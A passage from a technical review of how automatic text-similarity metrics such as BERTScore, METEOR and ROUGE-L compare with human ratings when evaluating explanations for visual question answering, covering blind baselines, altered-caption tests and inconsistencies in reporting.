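In the same study, BERTScore and people also rank two models in the same order on two datasets. On VQA-X, the large model beats the multi-task model on both BERTScore (87.2 to 86.8) and human ratings (89.5 to 87.8). On e-SNLI-VE, it leads by 80.9 to 80.3 on BERTScore and by 85.7 to 80.4 on human ratings. Another table in the paper gives the multi-task model's human score as 78.9, which doesn't change the order.

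Metrics and people also rank the systems alike in two further comparisons. Sammani and colleagues tested NLX-GPT on e-SNLI-VE with and without a list of concepts detected in the image. The list raised all five metrics, and the human score rose from 66.3 to 67.4. Plüster and colleagues reprint another group's results, in which VL-BART has a higher BERTScore and a higher human score than VL-T5 on all three datasets. However, the human scores in these comparisons all differ by less than 4 points, so they are weaker evidence than the reversal on VCR.

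### Two groups of raters

The metrics seem to fail even more badly when comparing OFA-X with e-UG on e-SNLI-VE. OFA-X scores lower than e-UG on METEOR (18.6 against 19.6) and BERTScore (80.9 against 81.7), the two metrics that Kayser and colleagues found most reliable. But its human score is much higher (85.7 against 68.9).

But different people rated the two systems. OFA-X's raters gave the e-SNLI-VE references an average of 85.0, while e-UG's raters gave them 76.2. The references came from the same dataset, so most of that difference probably reflects the raters and the procedure.

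Several changes could have contributed. Kayser and colleagues required workers to have a 98% approval rate and blocked submissions with too many wrong answers. Plüster and colleagues required a 90% approval rate and Amazon's "master" qualification, dropped the block, and collected at least five ratings per explanation instead of three. Both studies discarded ratings from people who had answered the question incorrectly.

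Subtracting each group's score for the references gives a rough correction:

| Dataset | e-UG | References, e-UG's raters | Difference | OFA-X large | References, OFA-X's raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 71.5 | 84.5 | −13.0 | 89.5 | 89.9 | −0.4 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 68.9 | 76.2 | −7.3 | 85.7 | 85.0 | +0.7 |
| VCR | 65.1 | 77.3 | −12.2 | 68.9 | 87.6 | −18.7 |

On e-SNLI-VE, OFA-X's lead shrinks from 16.8 points to 8.0, but the size of the lead depends on how the second group was generous. If they instead reduced every explanation's distance from a perfect 100 by the same proportion, e-UG would have scored about 80.4 with them, and OFA-X's lead would be 5.3 points. Either way, people seem to have preferred OFA-X's explanations, while METEOR and BERTScore wrongly favor e-UG's.

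The composite score, automatic S_E, does slightly better. It puts OFA-X at 46.3 and e-UG at 45.3, because OFA-X is well ahead on ROUGE-L and CIDEr. A reader would learn little from this one-point lead about the difference that people saw.

On VCR, the correction reverses the human ranking. OFA-X's raw score is 3.8 points higher than e-UG's, but it is further below the score for the references. BERTScore also puts OFA-X ahead (79.8 against 79.0), which matches the raw order but not the corrected one, so whether the metric succeeds here depends on a correction that nobody has tested. The three OFA-X versions were all rated under the same rules, so comparing them avoids most of this problem.

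The shortcomings that raters reported are harder to compare. Raters marked 10.8% of OFA-X's explanations as untrue to the image, compared with 15.9% of e-UG's. But Plüster and colleagues asked about shortcomings only after a "no" or "weak no", while Kayser and colleagues also let workers name one after a "weak yes", so some of the improvement may come from that change.

### When people prefer the model's explanation

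Plüster and colleagues also asked raters which explanation they preferred, the model's or the reference.

| Dataset | Preferred OFA-X | Preferred the reference | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 43.9% | 31.1% | 25.0% |
| e-SNLI-VE | 41.1% | 34.0% | 24.4% |
| VCR | 26.4% | 53.4% | 20.2% |

Given these preferences, a higher similarity score does not necessarily mean a better explanation. If OFA-X reproduced the e-SNLI-VE references word for word instead of writing its own explanations, its ROUGE-L and BERTScore would rise to 100, but its human score would go from 85.7 to about 85.0.

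For example, one e-SNLI-VE item pairs the hypothesis that two puppies drowned with a picture that contradicts it. Raters gave the reference explanation, "a dog and puppies are not the same", a score of 0.33 out of 1. They gave OFA-X's explanation, that the dogs cannot be walking and drowned at the same time, a score of 1.00, and every rater preferred it. Its ROUGE-L against the reference is only about 0.33, and a system could score higher by giving the same bad reason as the reference.

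Similarity to the reference can still be informative for some items. The e-SNLI-VE raters favoured the reference in about a third of their choices, and in those cases a model's explanation might improve by becoming more like it. But an average score combines these cases with the ones where greater similarity would make the explanation worse.

Poor references cannot be the whole problem, because BERTScore's clearest error came on VCR, where people preferred the references by two to one. Copying those references would have raised the large model's human score from 68.9 to about 87.6. But a model can also improve by giving a good reason that differs from the reference. One VCR question asks whether someone came outside in a hurry. The reference explanation is that everyone behind the person is dressed for cold weather and the person is not, while OFA-X's explanation is that the person is running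 away from a large open door. Raters gave OFA-X's explanation 0.80 and the reference 0.60, and the two share little wording.

### Larger comparisons of image descriptions

There appears to be no test with more systems for visual explanations, but Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) ran one for detailed image descriptions in *CapArena*. They collected 6,522 human votes on pairs of descriptions written by 14 vision-language models and by people. The best models, such as GPT-4o, matched or surpassed the human descriptions. To test a metric, they replaced each human vote with the metric's result for that pair and recomputed the ranking of the models.

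| Measure | Agreement with single votes | Rank correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| VDC-Score | 0.557 | 0.890 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| Length alone | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.474 | 0.424 |
| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.275 |
| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 |

METEOR ranks models fairly well, though with only 14 models the 95% interval for its correlation with human judgments runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Preferring the longer description does almost as well, so METEOR's emphasis on recall may reward length. Length may be a reasonable sign of quality when the task is to describe a picture in detail, but much less so when one short reason is enough.

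VDC-Score, which uses a language model to check a text against questions drawn from the reference, matches slightly fewer individual human votes than METEOR, but its ranking of the models is closer to the human ranking. Cheng and colleagues attribute such differences to systematic bias. A model's win rate under METEOR differed from its win rate under human votes by 8.2 percentage points on average, and METEOR consistently rated some models too high and others too low.

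Overlap metrics also failed in a study of captions for scientific figures. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Caption Generation in Scientific Documents* (2025) reports that its system's ROUGE and BLEU scores ran opposite to human preference. The human preference is uncertain too, because the evaluators agreed little about which captions were good (kappa of 0.154, where 0 is chance agreement).

Metrics do better when the correct text has little room to vary. In *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian places, people and culture, some of them about photographs. They found that overlap metrics evaluated the answers surprisingly well, and attribute this to the many names in the answers. If the question is which cave a photograph shows, a correct answer has to contain the cave's name, but an explanation of how someone recognised the cave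 could mention its ice, its entrance or a sign beside the path.

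## Tests that remove the image or alter the explanation

Comparisons between systems depend on the errors they happened to make, and two systems usually differ in many ways at once. A controlled test changes one thing, such as the model's access to the image or one word in the explanation, and measures how the score changes.

### Explanations written without the picture

The appendix of *e-ViL* tests explanations written without the image. RVT receives only a list of detected objects, and Kayser and colleagues suspected that it learned little from them. To check, they trained GPT-2 to write explanations from the question and answer alone. The table compares the automatic S_E scores of this blind baseline and the four systems.

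| Dataset | Blind baseline | RVT | PJ-X | FME | e-UG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 37.8 | 39.1 | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.4 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 43.6 | 44.0 | 38.4 | 40.6 | 45.3 |
| VCR | 26.3 | 26.3 | 18.4 | 34.8 | 27.6 |

On e-SNLI-VE, the blind baseline reaches 96% of e-UG's score and beats PJ-X and FME, which use image features. On VCR, it ties with RVT and beats PJ-X by almost eight points. It comes last on VQA-X, but its BERTScore there (85.3) is slightly higher than FME's (85.2) and PJ-X's (84.6).

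The baseline does get some information about the picture from the answer. Kayser and colleagues give the VQA-X example "Because there is a bed in the room", which they expect to fit its question and answer in most cases, whatever the photograph shows. A guess like this deserves a good score when it is right, but it can also score well when it is wrong, as with the surfing dog, if it resembles the reference. People looking at the photographs could tell right guesses from wrong ones, but nobody had them rate the blind baseline's explanations.

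People's ratings of RVT give a rough idea of how they might have rated the blind baseline, since the two have almost the same automatic scores. RVT's average human rating across the three datasets was 62.8, higher than PJ-X (59.2) and FME (60.1). Explanations that depend little on the image can evidently satisfy raters fairly often, so the baseline scores well partly because the reasons can be guessed. But on e-SNLI-VE, people rated e-UG 9.5 points above RVT, while its automatic S_E score was only 1.3 points higher. On that dataset, the metrics probably miss much of what a better view of the image adds.

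### Removing inputs one at a time

The blind baseline falls furthest behind e-UG on VQA-X, the dataset that Kayser and colleagues criticise for its guessable reasons. If guessable reasons fully explained its performance, the baseline should do best there. A later experiment suggests that the gap may have little to do with the image.

Ambsdorf retrained e-UG with some inputs removed from GPT-2, the part that writes the explanation. In the full system, GPT-2 receives the question and the predicted answer as text, along with features from UNITER, the network that processes the image and question together. One variant drops the UNITER features, which leaves GPT-2 with the same inputs as the blind baseline. Another gives GPT-2 only the answer. The S_E values below come from applying the e-ViL formula to the published component scores.

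| Inputs to GPT-2 | VQA-X METEOR | VQA-X BERTScore | VQA-X S_E | e-SNLI-VE METEOR | e-SNLI-VE BERTScore | e-SNLI-VE S_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question, answer | 20.6 | 86.4 | 43.0 | 19.2 | 81.6 | 44.8 |
| Features, answer | 20.9 | 86.1 | 42.8 | 19.3 | 81.4 | 44.8 |
| Features, question | 22.1 | 86.6 | 45.1 | 19.6 | 81.6 | 45.2 |
| Features only | 20.7 | 86.0 | 42.5 | 19.4 | 81.6 | 44.9 |
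| Question, answer (blind) | 21.6 | 86.6 | 44.1 | 19.2 | 81.2 | 44.0 |
| Answer only | 18.0 | 83.4 | 36.8 | 8.8 | 75.0 | 17.7 |

On VQA-X, the blind variant scores about one point higher than the full system. This difference is probably noise, since Ambsdorf's version of e-UG also scores 2.4 points below the published one. But the blind variant is only 1.3 points below the published e-UG, while the original blind baseline is 7.6 points below it. The two blind models have the same inputs, so the difference between them probably comes from training settings or the choice of test items.

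The answer-only variant gets an S_E of 17.7 on e-SNLI-VE. Adding the hypothesis raises the score to 44.0, and adding the image features raises it by only another 0.8. On VQA-X, the answer-only variant scores 36.8, which is 86% of the full system's score. Ambsdorf attributes the difference between the datasets to the number of possible answers, 3,129 on VQA-X and three on e-SNLI-VE, because a specific answer reveals much more about the expected explanation.

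One of Ambsdorf's examples shows that a blind explanation can fail without losing much overlap. The hypothesis is that a person is at a diner, ordering an omelette, and the answer is "contradiction". The full system explains that nobody can order an omelette while riding a horse. The blind variant explains that nobody can be in a diner and a restaurant at once, which is absurd because a diner is a restaurant. If the full system's sentence were the reference, the blind one would still get 0.67 on ROUGE-L, because both originally use the wording "A person cannot be … and … at the same time". Even the answer-only variant's sentence, which says a man cannot be sitting and standing, would get about 0.60.

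For another item, the hypothesis is that a group of people are waiting outside, and the blind variant adds that they are in a park. Ambsdorf noticed that this variant tended to introduce details with no basis in the image or the hypothesis, while the variants with UNITER features produced explanations of comparable quality. The metric scores barely reflected this difference. The observation comes from one person reading examples, without blinded ratings or a count of the errors, so it doesn't show how much worse the blind explanations were overall. Ambsdorf also notes that human ratings are needed to confirm the conclusion. The experiment leaves out VCR because the retrained model answered only 35.1% of VCR questions correctly, about half the published accuracy.

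### The right photograph, the wrong one or none

The e-ViL systems are old, and a blind score close to theirs might mean that they used images poorly. A more recent experiment tests much stronger models, though on a different task. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) collected posts from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback. Each post has a photograph, a title, a description and at least three critiques by other users. For 500 of these posts, models wrote critiques from the original title and description, along with the right photograph, a photograph from another post, or no photograph.

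The researchers compared every critique with the same three human critiques and kept the highest similarity. They measured similarity in two ways. One represents each whole critique as a single vector and takes the cosine between two vectors. The other is BERTScore, rescaled so that 0 is the expected score for unrelated texts. The table shows five of the nine models, each prompted to write 50 to 150 words.

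| Model | Cosine, right photo | Cosine, wrong photo | Cosine, no photo | BERTScore, right photo | BERTScore, wrong photo | BERTScore, no photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.651 | 0.541 | 0.579 | 0.099 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.634 | 0.527 | 0.541 | 0.085 | 0.059 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.649 | 0.544 | 0.579 | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.643 | 0.531 | 0.598 | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
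| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.598 | 0.513 | 0.603 | 0.056 | 0.043 | 0.090 |

Across all the models and prompts tested, the average cosine is 0.104 higher with the right photograph than with the wrong one, but only about 0.03 higher than with no photograph. Most of the similarity therefore comes from the text of the post and a general style of critique. The photograph helps Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 most, while LLaVA-1.6 scores higher without it on both measures. The best current models may thus be easier to tell apart from a blind baseline than models were in 2021.

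The two measures give different results on whether a wrong photograph is worse than none. Every model gets its lowest cosine score with the wrong photograph. But four of the nine models, including the three at the top of the table, get a higher BERTScore with the wrong photograph than with none. One possible reason is that describing the wrong subject changes the vector for the whole text, while BERTScore matches individual words, and most critiques share a vocabulary of light, framing and colour.

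The BERTScore differences are also small in absolute terms. GPT-5.5 loses 0.029 when given the wrong photograph. If unrelated texts averaged 0.70 before rescaling, that loss would be less than one point on *e-ViL*'s 100-point scale. Length can affect the score more than the picture does. When Ghiasvand and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-397B for 30 to 60 words instead of 50 to 150, its BERTScore rose by 0.053, about six times the gain from seeing the photograph (0.009).

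A model and a person can make different points even when their critiques have a cosine of 0.65. Two people rated 150 pairs of model and human critiques for similarity in substance on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.59, between "mostly different" and "half similar". The human critiques had an average cosine of 0.514 with one another, lower than GPT-5.5's score with the wrong photograph. That comparison slightly favours the models, because each model critique has three human critiques to match and each human critique has only two.

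In visual question answering, the question and answer play much the same role as the text of the post, because the model and the human writer can both use them. This part of the result probably carries over, but the effect may not be the same size, since critiques are long and express opinions on which competent photographers disagree.

### BERTScore's high floor

Before training OFA on A-OKVQA, Whitehouse and colleagues prompted it for explanations with phrases such as "this is because". It mostly replied with "yes", "no" or a short phrase, so its output, unlike a blind explanation, often didn't look like an explanation.

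| System on A-OKVQA | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE | BERTScore | Automatic S_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA before training | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 68.6 | 7.9 |
| Separate trained OFA models | 48.5 | 23.6 | 86.8 | 22.5 | 86.0 | 48.3 |
| UMAE, trained on several datasets | 52.6 | 24.8 | 101.1 | 23.3 | 88.2 | 50.8 |

Scores on the four overlap metrics are all below 5, but BERTScore is 68.6. Whitehouse and colleagues warn in a footnote that this value does not reflect how valid the outputs are.

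The value is high because BERTScore compares contextual vectors, which often have fairly high cosines even for unrelated words, so nearly every possible score is high. For example, the whole candidate might be "yes" and the reference the ten-word sentence about the surfing dog. If the cosines between "yes" and the ten reference words averaged 0.65 (the recall) and the highest was 0.75 (the precision), F1 would be 2 × 0.65 × 0.75 / 1.40, or about 0.70.

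The usable range of scores is therefore much narrower than 0 to 100. In this table, mostly one-word replies score less than 20 points below the best system. UMAE's 2.2-point lead over the separate models is more than a tenth of that gap.

Rescaling makes this easier to see. If unrelated sentences averaged 65, the three BERTScores would become 10, 60 and 66. But rescaling only stretches and shifts the scale, so it doesn't change the ranking of explanations or the metric's rank correlation with human ratings. It can also make the e-ViL composite meaningless, because the composite uses a harmonic mean and rescaled scores can be negative, as they were for the longest photo critiques (−0.08 for Qwen3.5-397B with no length limit).

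The composite score, S_E, correctly rates the one-word replies low. It is the harmonic mean of NGRAMScore and BERTScore, so the very low overlap scores keep it at 7.9, and even a perfect BERTScore would raise it only to 8.0. An ordinary average of the two would give 36. Researchers who use BERTScore alone are more likely to overrate these replies, especially if they read 68.6 as a percentage.

Rescaling doesn't remove the credit for generic text either. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) searched COCO's training captions for the sentence that would get the best BLEU score if used for every test photograph. They found "A pizza is sitting on top of a table".

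| Metric | Pizza sentence for every photo | Captioning system | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 34.8 | 55.5 | 63% |
| BERTScore, rescaled | 0.373 | 0.628 | 59% |
| METEOR | 10.5 | 26.5 | 40% |
| CIDEr | 0.07 | 1.06 | 7% |

BERTScore is already rescaled here, yet the sentence still scores 59% as high as the system. The usual baseline for rescaling comes from randomly paired sentences, which have less in common than two captions of different photographs. Explanations within a dataset also share stock phrases, so a more informative baseline would be the average score of an explanation against the references for a different item in the same dataset.

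CIDEr does best because it gives little weight to wording that appears with many pictures. Ambsdorf's answer-only variant confirms this on e-SNLI-VE, where it learned one simple pattern per label and had a CIDEr of 12.7, compared with 84.2 for the full system. On VQA-X, however, the same kind of model scored 53.1, or 80% of the full system's 66.7. An explanation built around the answer contains words that are rare in the dataset as a whole but easy to predict for that item, and CIDEr gives those words more weight.

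### One wrong noun

The next group of tests edits the model's text without changing the model. *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017) provides the best-known material, a set of altered COCO captions. Each has one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" where the photograph shows a bicycle. The original noun was one that more than one person had used to describe the photograph, and the replacement was the candidate that was hardest for a captioning model to detect.

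Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, tested metrics on true and altered captions that were originally used to test models. For each of 32,000 photographs, they checked whether a metric scored the true caption higher than the altered one. Guessing would be right half the time. They also used an older set of caption pairs, always with five references. In some pairs one caption was wrong, and in others both were correct and the test was whether the metric matched people's preference.

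| Metric | One wrong noun, one reference | One wrong noun, four references | One wrong caption | Both captions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 71.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% | 63.7% |
| METEOR | 78.8% | 85.4% | 97.7% | 63.8% |
| CIDEr | 82.5% | 90.6% | 98.1% | 65.1% |
| SPICE | 75.5% | 86.1% | 96.3% | 63.6% |
| BERTScore | 88.6% | 92.1% | 96.2% | 65.4% |

On this evidence, reference-based metrics can detect false statements about a picture. The metrics almost always detect a wrong caption, and BERTScore detects the wrong noun in nearly nine cases out of ten with a single reference.

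They can do so when the reference mentions the relevant thing, which the test's design makes likely. *Mutual Information Divergence* (2022) reports that the original noun appears in the references for roughly 67% of items with one reference and 87% of items with four. A rule that looks for the noun in the references and guesses when it is absent would be right in q + (1 − q)/2 of cases, where q is the share of items whose references contain the noun. That gives 83.5% with one reference and 93.5% with four. Only BERTScore beats this rule with one reference, probably because it can connect the noun to a related word, and none of the five metrics beats it with four.

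References for explanations probably contain the decisive word less often. For example, a reference that says the girl has a big smile doesn't help in judging whether her team scored or lost. With q at 30%, the lookup rule would be right in only 65% of cases. The results with one reference are also the most comparable to VCR, which has one reference per item.

For *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), researchers ran a newer version of the test, in which CIDEr beat the other rule-based metrics by about ten points. Some metrics that use both the image and references did considerably worse without the references. The researchers interpret this as showing that references are needed to detect objects that aren't in the image. The high share of references containing the original noun may account for some of that advantage.

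This test's results should also be read with caution because the true and false captions differ by only one noun, so even a small penalty for the error decides which one scores higher. Two real explanations usually differ in wording throughout, and the penalty for a false noun then has to outweigh the effect of all the other differences in phrasing. In the surfing example, the penalty was too small to do that.

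### How large the penalty is

Caglayan and colleagues measured the size of such penalties. For each COCO photograph, they scored one human caption against the other four, as if a system had written it. Then they altered the captions in several ways. In each of the last two rows of the table, a placeholder replaces 16.7% of all words.

| Change to the captions | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr | BERTScore, rescaled |
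|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 24.4 | 0.896 | 0.551 |
| "Woman" becomes "man" | 47.0 | 24.2 | 0.889 | 0.549 |
| Placeholder for every "a" | 34.8 | 20.0 | 0.490 | 0.480 |
| Placeholder for random content words | 41.7 | 19.6 | 0.500 | 0.413 |

Replacing every "woman" with "man" in the captions lowers ROUGE-L by less than half a point, largely because "woman" makes up only 0.54% of the words. If captions average ten words, the change affects about one caption in 19. Those captions lose about seven points, but averaging over the dataset hides the loss. A system that regularly makes one specific kind of mistake could therefore lose very little in its published score.

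ROUGE-L does worst when removing "a" is compared with removing the same number of content words. It drops 12.6 points without the articles but only 5.7 without the content words. CIDEr penalises both removals about equally, and METEOR penalises the loss of content words slightly more. BERTScore is the most sensible of the four in this test, dropping 0.138 without the content words and 0.071 without the articles.

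Even BERTScore can penalise a harmless change as much as a serious error. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a study of computer-written reports on spine scans, paraphrasing a report lowered BERTScore by 6.6%. Reversing a negation, which can turn a healthy finding into a disease, lowered it by the same amount. Moving a finding to the wrong part of the spine lowered it by 5.3%, while superficial changes to the report's structure lowered it by 11.5%.

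Tests on translations show a similar result for negation. *REBEAL* (2026) damaged translations in seven ways and recorded how often a metric failed to score the clean version higher. BERTScore failed for only 5% of the translations with a reversed meaning. But its score dropped by an average of just 0.011 for these translations, compared with 0.094 for what the study calls minor noise. In a comparison between two translators, a few minor errors could therefore easily outweigh a reversed statement.

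The same study found that BERTScore failed for 95% of translations in which names or other entities had changed, and scored those translations higher on average. This increase is harder to interpret, because changing a name should normally remove a match with the reference. It probably depends on how the study constructed or chose its test sentences. Metrics trained on human ratings did better but still failed in about a quarter of cases.

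Results for one language may not hold for another. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that negation lowered ROUGE and BERTScore more in Tamil and Telugu than in the other Indian languages it covers. ROUGE was generally more sensitive to the alterations. That isn't necessarily an advantage, because some alterations only replaced words with synonyms, which should lower a score only slightly.

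### Negation and order in an explanation

The studies of altered text mostly concern captions, translations and medical reports. Few have tested explanations of visual answers, but the metrics apply the same formulas to them, so we can work out how some changes would affect the scores. Suppose the reference for "Is the girl happy?" is "she is smiling and her team just scored". One candidate gives both reasons in the opposite order, and another denies the smile.

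| Candidate | Effect on meaning | ROUGE-L | METEOR (2005 settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her team just scored and she is smiling" | none | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| "she is not smiling and her team just scored" | one reason reversed | 0.95 | 0.98 |

ROUGE-L counts only words that appear in the same order as in the reference, so swapping the two reasons halves the score. Adding "not" barely lowers it, because all eight reference words still appear in order. METEOR penalizes reordering much less, but it also scores the false candidate slightly higher than the true one.

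A similar problem arises in VCR, where explanations refer to people by number. One reference reads "3 looks uncomfortable and 1 looks as if he is not happy". Swapping the two numbers attributes each person's mood to the other, but ROUGE-L would fall only to 0.83 and METEOR to 0.98, since every word in the altered sentence also appears in the reference.

The exact penalties in the other fields don't apply to explanations, partly because the penalty for an error depends on the length of the text. If a candidate copies its reference except for one wrong word, ROUGE-L is 0.89 for a nine-word explanation and 0.98 for a 60-word one. A false detail therefore lowers the score less in the longer explanations that current models write, even if the reference is equally long and mentions the same thing.

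Text-overlap and embedding metrics show the same weakness on long texts with natural errors. *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions* (2025) compared metric scores with the number of errors in model-written instructions, where a step can use the right words and still be impossible to carry out. BLEU and BERTScore had no significant correlation with the error count, while a score based on the structure of the steps had a moderate one. Explanations seldom depend on a long sequence of steps, but they do depend on how their statements fit together, and metrics that match words or vectors give little weight to that.

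## How papers report these scores, and why the numbers are hard to compare

Researchers who rely on a metric could check it against human ratings on their own task, but few do. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 110 papers from 2023: all 36 in the main programme of INLG, a specialist conference on text generation, and 74 from the generation track of ACL, a larger conference. Of the 102 papers that evaluated a system, 98 used automatic metrics, and 53 combined them with human evaluation. Among those 53, papers that related the two sets of results, whether with statistics or only in words, were "very much in the minority".

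The papers contain 634 uses of metrics, under 283 different names. They give no reason for choosing the metric in 486 of these uses. In 65, the stated reason is that they follow earlier work, and in only five it is that the metric correlates with human judgement. The most common families are BLEU (95 uses) and ROUGE (92), followed by BERTScore (40), METEOR (27) and CIDEr (8).

The labels behind some of these counts are uncertain. In a trial, six of the surveyors labelled the same four papers. Their agreement on whether a paper had related its metrics to human ratings was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect, and they then revised their guidelines. The survey also has no category for explanations of images, so it is indirect evidence about this field.

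Research on visual explanations started with better evidence for choosing metrics, because *e-ViL* measured how well they correlate with people's ratings. Plüster and colleagues put METEOR and BERTScore in their main table because these two had correlated best. That is a better reason than most in the survey, although both pooled correlations were below 0.3.

### What recent papers conclude from the scores

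There seems to be no similar survey of papers on visual explanations. A few recent examples show how much reporting varies, but not what is typical.

AVID, the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues on conflicts between a video's sound and picture, measures "reasoning quality" with the overlap metrics BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR. Its main results include no grades from people or a model judge. The researchers also trained an existing model, Qwen3-Omni, on the benchmark's data to produce AVID-Qwen. The table shows results on short clips.

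| Model | Detects a conflict | Names its type | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 52.6% | 55.0% | 2.2 | 21.7 | 23.8 |
| AVID-Qwen | 61.3% | 55.5% | 6.2 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.7% | 57.1% | 2.5 | 21.2 | 22.6 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that BLEU-4 rose 2.8-fold and conclude that their data improves fine-grained understanding. But ROUGE-L rose by only 22% and METEOR by 9%, and accuracy at naming the type of conflict hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than AVID-Qwen at detecting and naming conflicts, yet its BLEU-4 is less than half as high. Much of the increase in BLEU-4 may therefore come from learning how the benchmark's references are worded. After training, AVID-Qwen also detects more conflicts and locates them much more precisely in full videos. These results are stronger evidence of improvement than BLEU-4 because they do not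 depend on wording.

The explanation scores cover only conflicts that a model detected, which makes the results on full videos hard to compare. About three quarters of these videos contain a conflict. The smaller Video-SALMONN 2 model was right about only 25.1% of the videos, roughly what it would get by always answering that there was no conflict, so its ROUGE-L score probably rests on very few explanations. That score was 6.45, almost the same as the 6.46 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right about 81.6%.

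Other researchers add human judgement. Yuan and colleagues (2025) used it alongside the automatic S_E, and the ChartQA-X researchers also collected people's preferences. Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026) combined human ratings with BERTScore, but they were asking how closely models resemble human critics, and a similarity score is much better suited to measuring that than validity.

Sun's thesis on text-only models, submitted in July 2026, lists three common ways to assess the plausibility and utility of explanations: comparing them with human-written ones, having people rate them, and studying whether they help people with a task. Sun uses "proxy" more narrowly, for agreement between the words a method highlights and those people highlight. Sun's own projects used human raters to assess written explanations.

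An explanation's similarity to a human one may well be a sign that it is plausible, but that isn't enough to show that it is valid. The false surfing explanation, for example, is plausible to anyone who can't see that the surfer is a dog.

### One metric name, several numbers

Two research groups can get different scores from the same metric. Sammani and colleagues scored one set of NLX-GPT's explanations on e-SNLI-VE with two software packages. The table also includes the version of NLX-GPT that does not receive a list of concepts detected in the image.

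| Version and package | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without concepts, first package | 35.7 | 11.9 | 33.4 | 18.1 | 114.7 |
| With concepts, first package | 37.0 | 12.9 | 34.2 | 18.8 | 117.4 |
| With concepts, second package | 35.3 | 11.9 | 33.1 | 18.7 | 112.5 |

The last two rows are scores for the same explanations. On every metric except METEOR, changing the package lowers the score by at least as much as the concept list raised it. Someone who compared the first row with the last might conclude that the list made the explanations slightly worse.

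Sammani and colleagues tried the second package because they suspected that Kayser and colleagues had used different rarity weights for CIDEr. The second package's score of 112.5 is still far above e-UG's 85.9, so it remains unclear whether the weights differed. A proper test would score both systems' explanations with the same code. Rarity weights can't explain the changes in BLEU and ROUGE-L, which don't use them. The packages probably split the text into words differently or use slightly different formulas.

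Rarity weights can still change scores a lot, because they depend on which references the software counts. In the surfing example, "surfboard" and "wave" each occurred with 10 of 1,000 images, and the false candidate's single-word cosine was 0.79. If the software counted references from a collection with more beach scenes, where each word occurred with 100 of 1,000 images, their log weights would fall from 2 to 1. The cosine for the same two sentences would then be 3/√28, or 0.57. If researchers count only the references for questions that a system answered correctly, even two systems tested on the same set can get different weights.

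Tokenisation, the splitting of text into words, also affects scores. One VCR reference reads "There 's a bottle of champagne near it", with a space before the apostrophe. Suppose a model writes the same sentence with "There's" as one word. If the software splits "There's" into two tokens, ROUGE-L is 1. If it splits only at spaces, six of the reference's eight tokens match and ROUGE-L falls to 0.79. A full stop attached to the model's last word would lower it to 0.66.

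Scoring explanations on VCR also requires deciding how to handle mentions of people in the image. OFA-X, the model from Plüster and colleagues, identifies each person by the coordinates of a box around them. The researchers removed these coordinates from the generated and reference explanations before scoring, so that matching coordinates would not inflate the results.

BERTScore depends on its encoder, the network that turns words into vectors. Plüster and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small encoder, and state that Kayser and colleagues did the same, although the e-ViL paper itself does not name one. Their appendix also reprints BERTScores from two other groups, which are much higher:

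| Dataset | OFA-X, BERTScore | VL-BART, BERTScore | OFA-X, human S_E | VL-BART, human S_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 87.2 | 91.2 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 80.9 | 89.3 | 85.7 | 71.5 |
| VCR | 79.8 | 86.6 | 68.9 | 29.5 |

VL-BART scores much higher on BERTScore but much lower in the human ratings. Different people rated the two models, but the BERTScore gap is probably due to the groups using different encoders. Plüster and colleagues left the other groups' results out of the main comparison because they could not verify them without the source code, which was unavailable.

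The choice of encoder can also change which explanations are included. Sammani and colleagues used a BERTScore threshold of 0.92 to filter VCR answers, so more answers would pass with an encoder that tends to give higher scores. Rescaling BERTScore against randomly paired sentences also changes the numbers.

Adding a second reference raised the ROUGE-L score of the valid surfing explanation from 0.30 to 0.90, so scores from datasets with different numbers of references are not comparable.

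System names can be ambiguous too. The CIDEr score given for FME on VQA-X may be 77.9, 81.2, 87.0 or 88.8, depending on the version and on which explanations are counted. Kayser and colleagues had no code for FME, so they rebuilt its base version. The rebuilt version scored 77.9, while the original scored 81.2 under the same settings. Counting only explanations of correct answers raised the rebuilt version's score to 87.0. Sammani and colleagues list 88.8, probably for a fuller version of the original. Their own model without pretraining scored 89.2 on all its explanations, which is 0.4 points above the 88.8 they list for FME and 11.3 points above the rebuilt version's 77.9.

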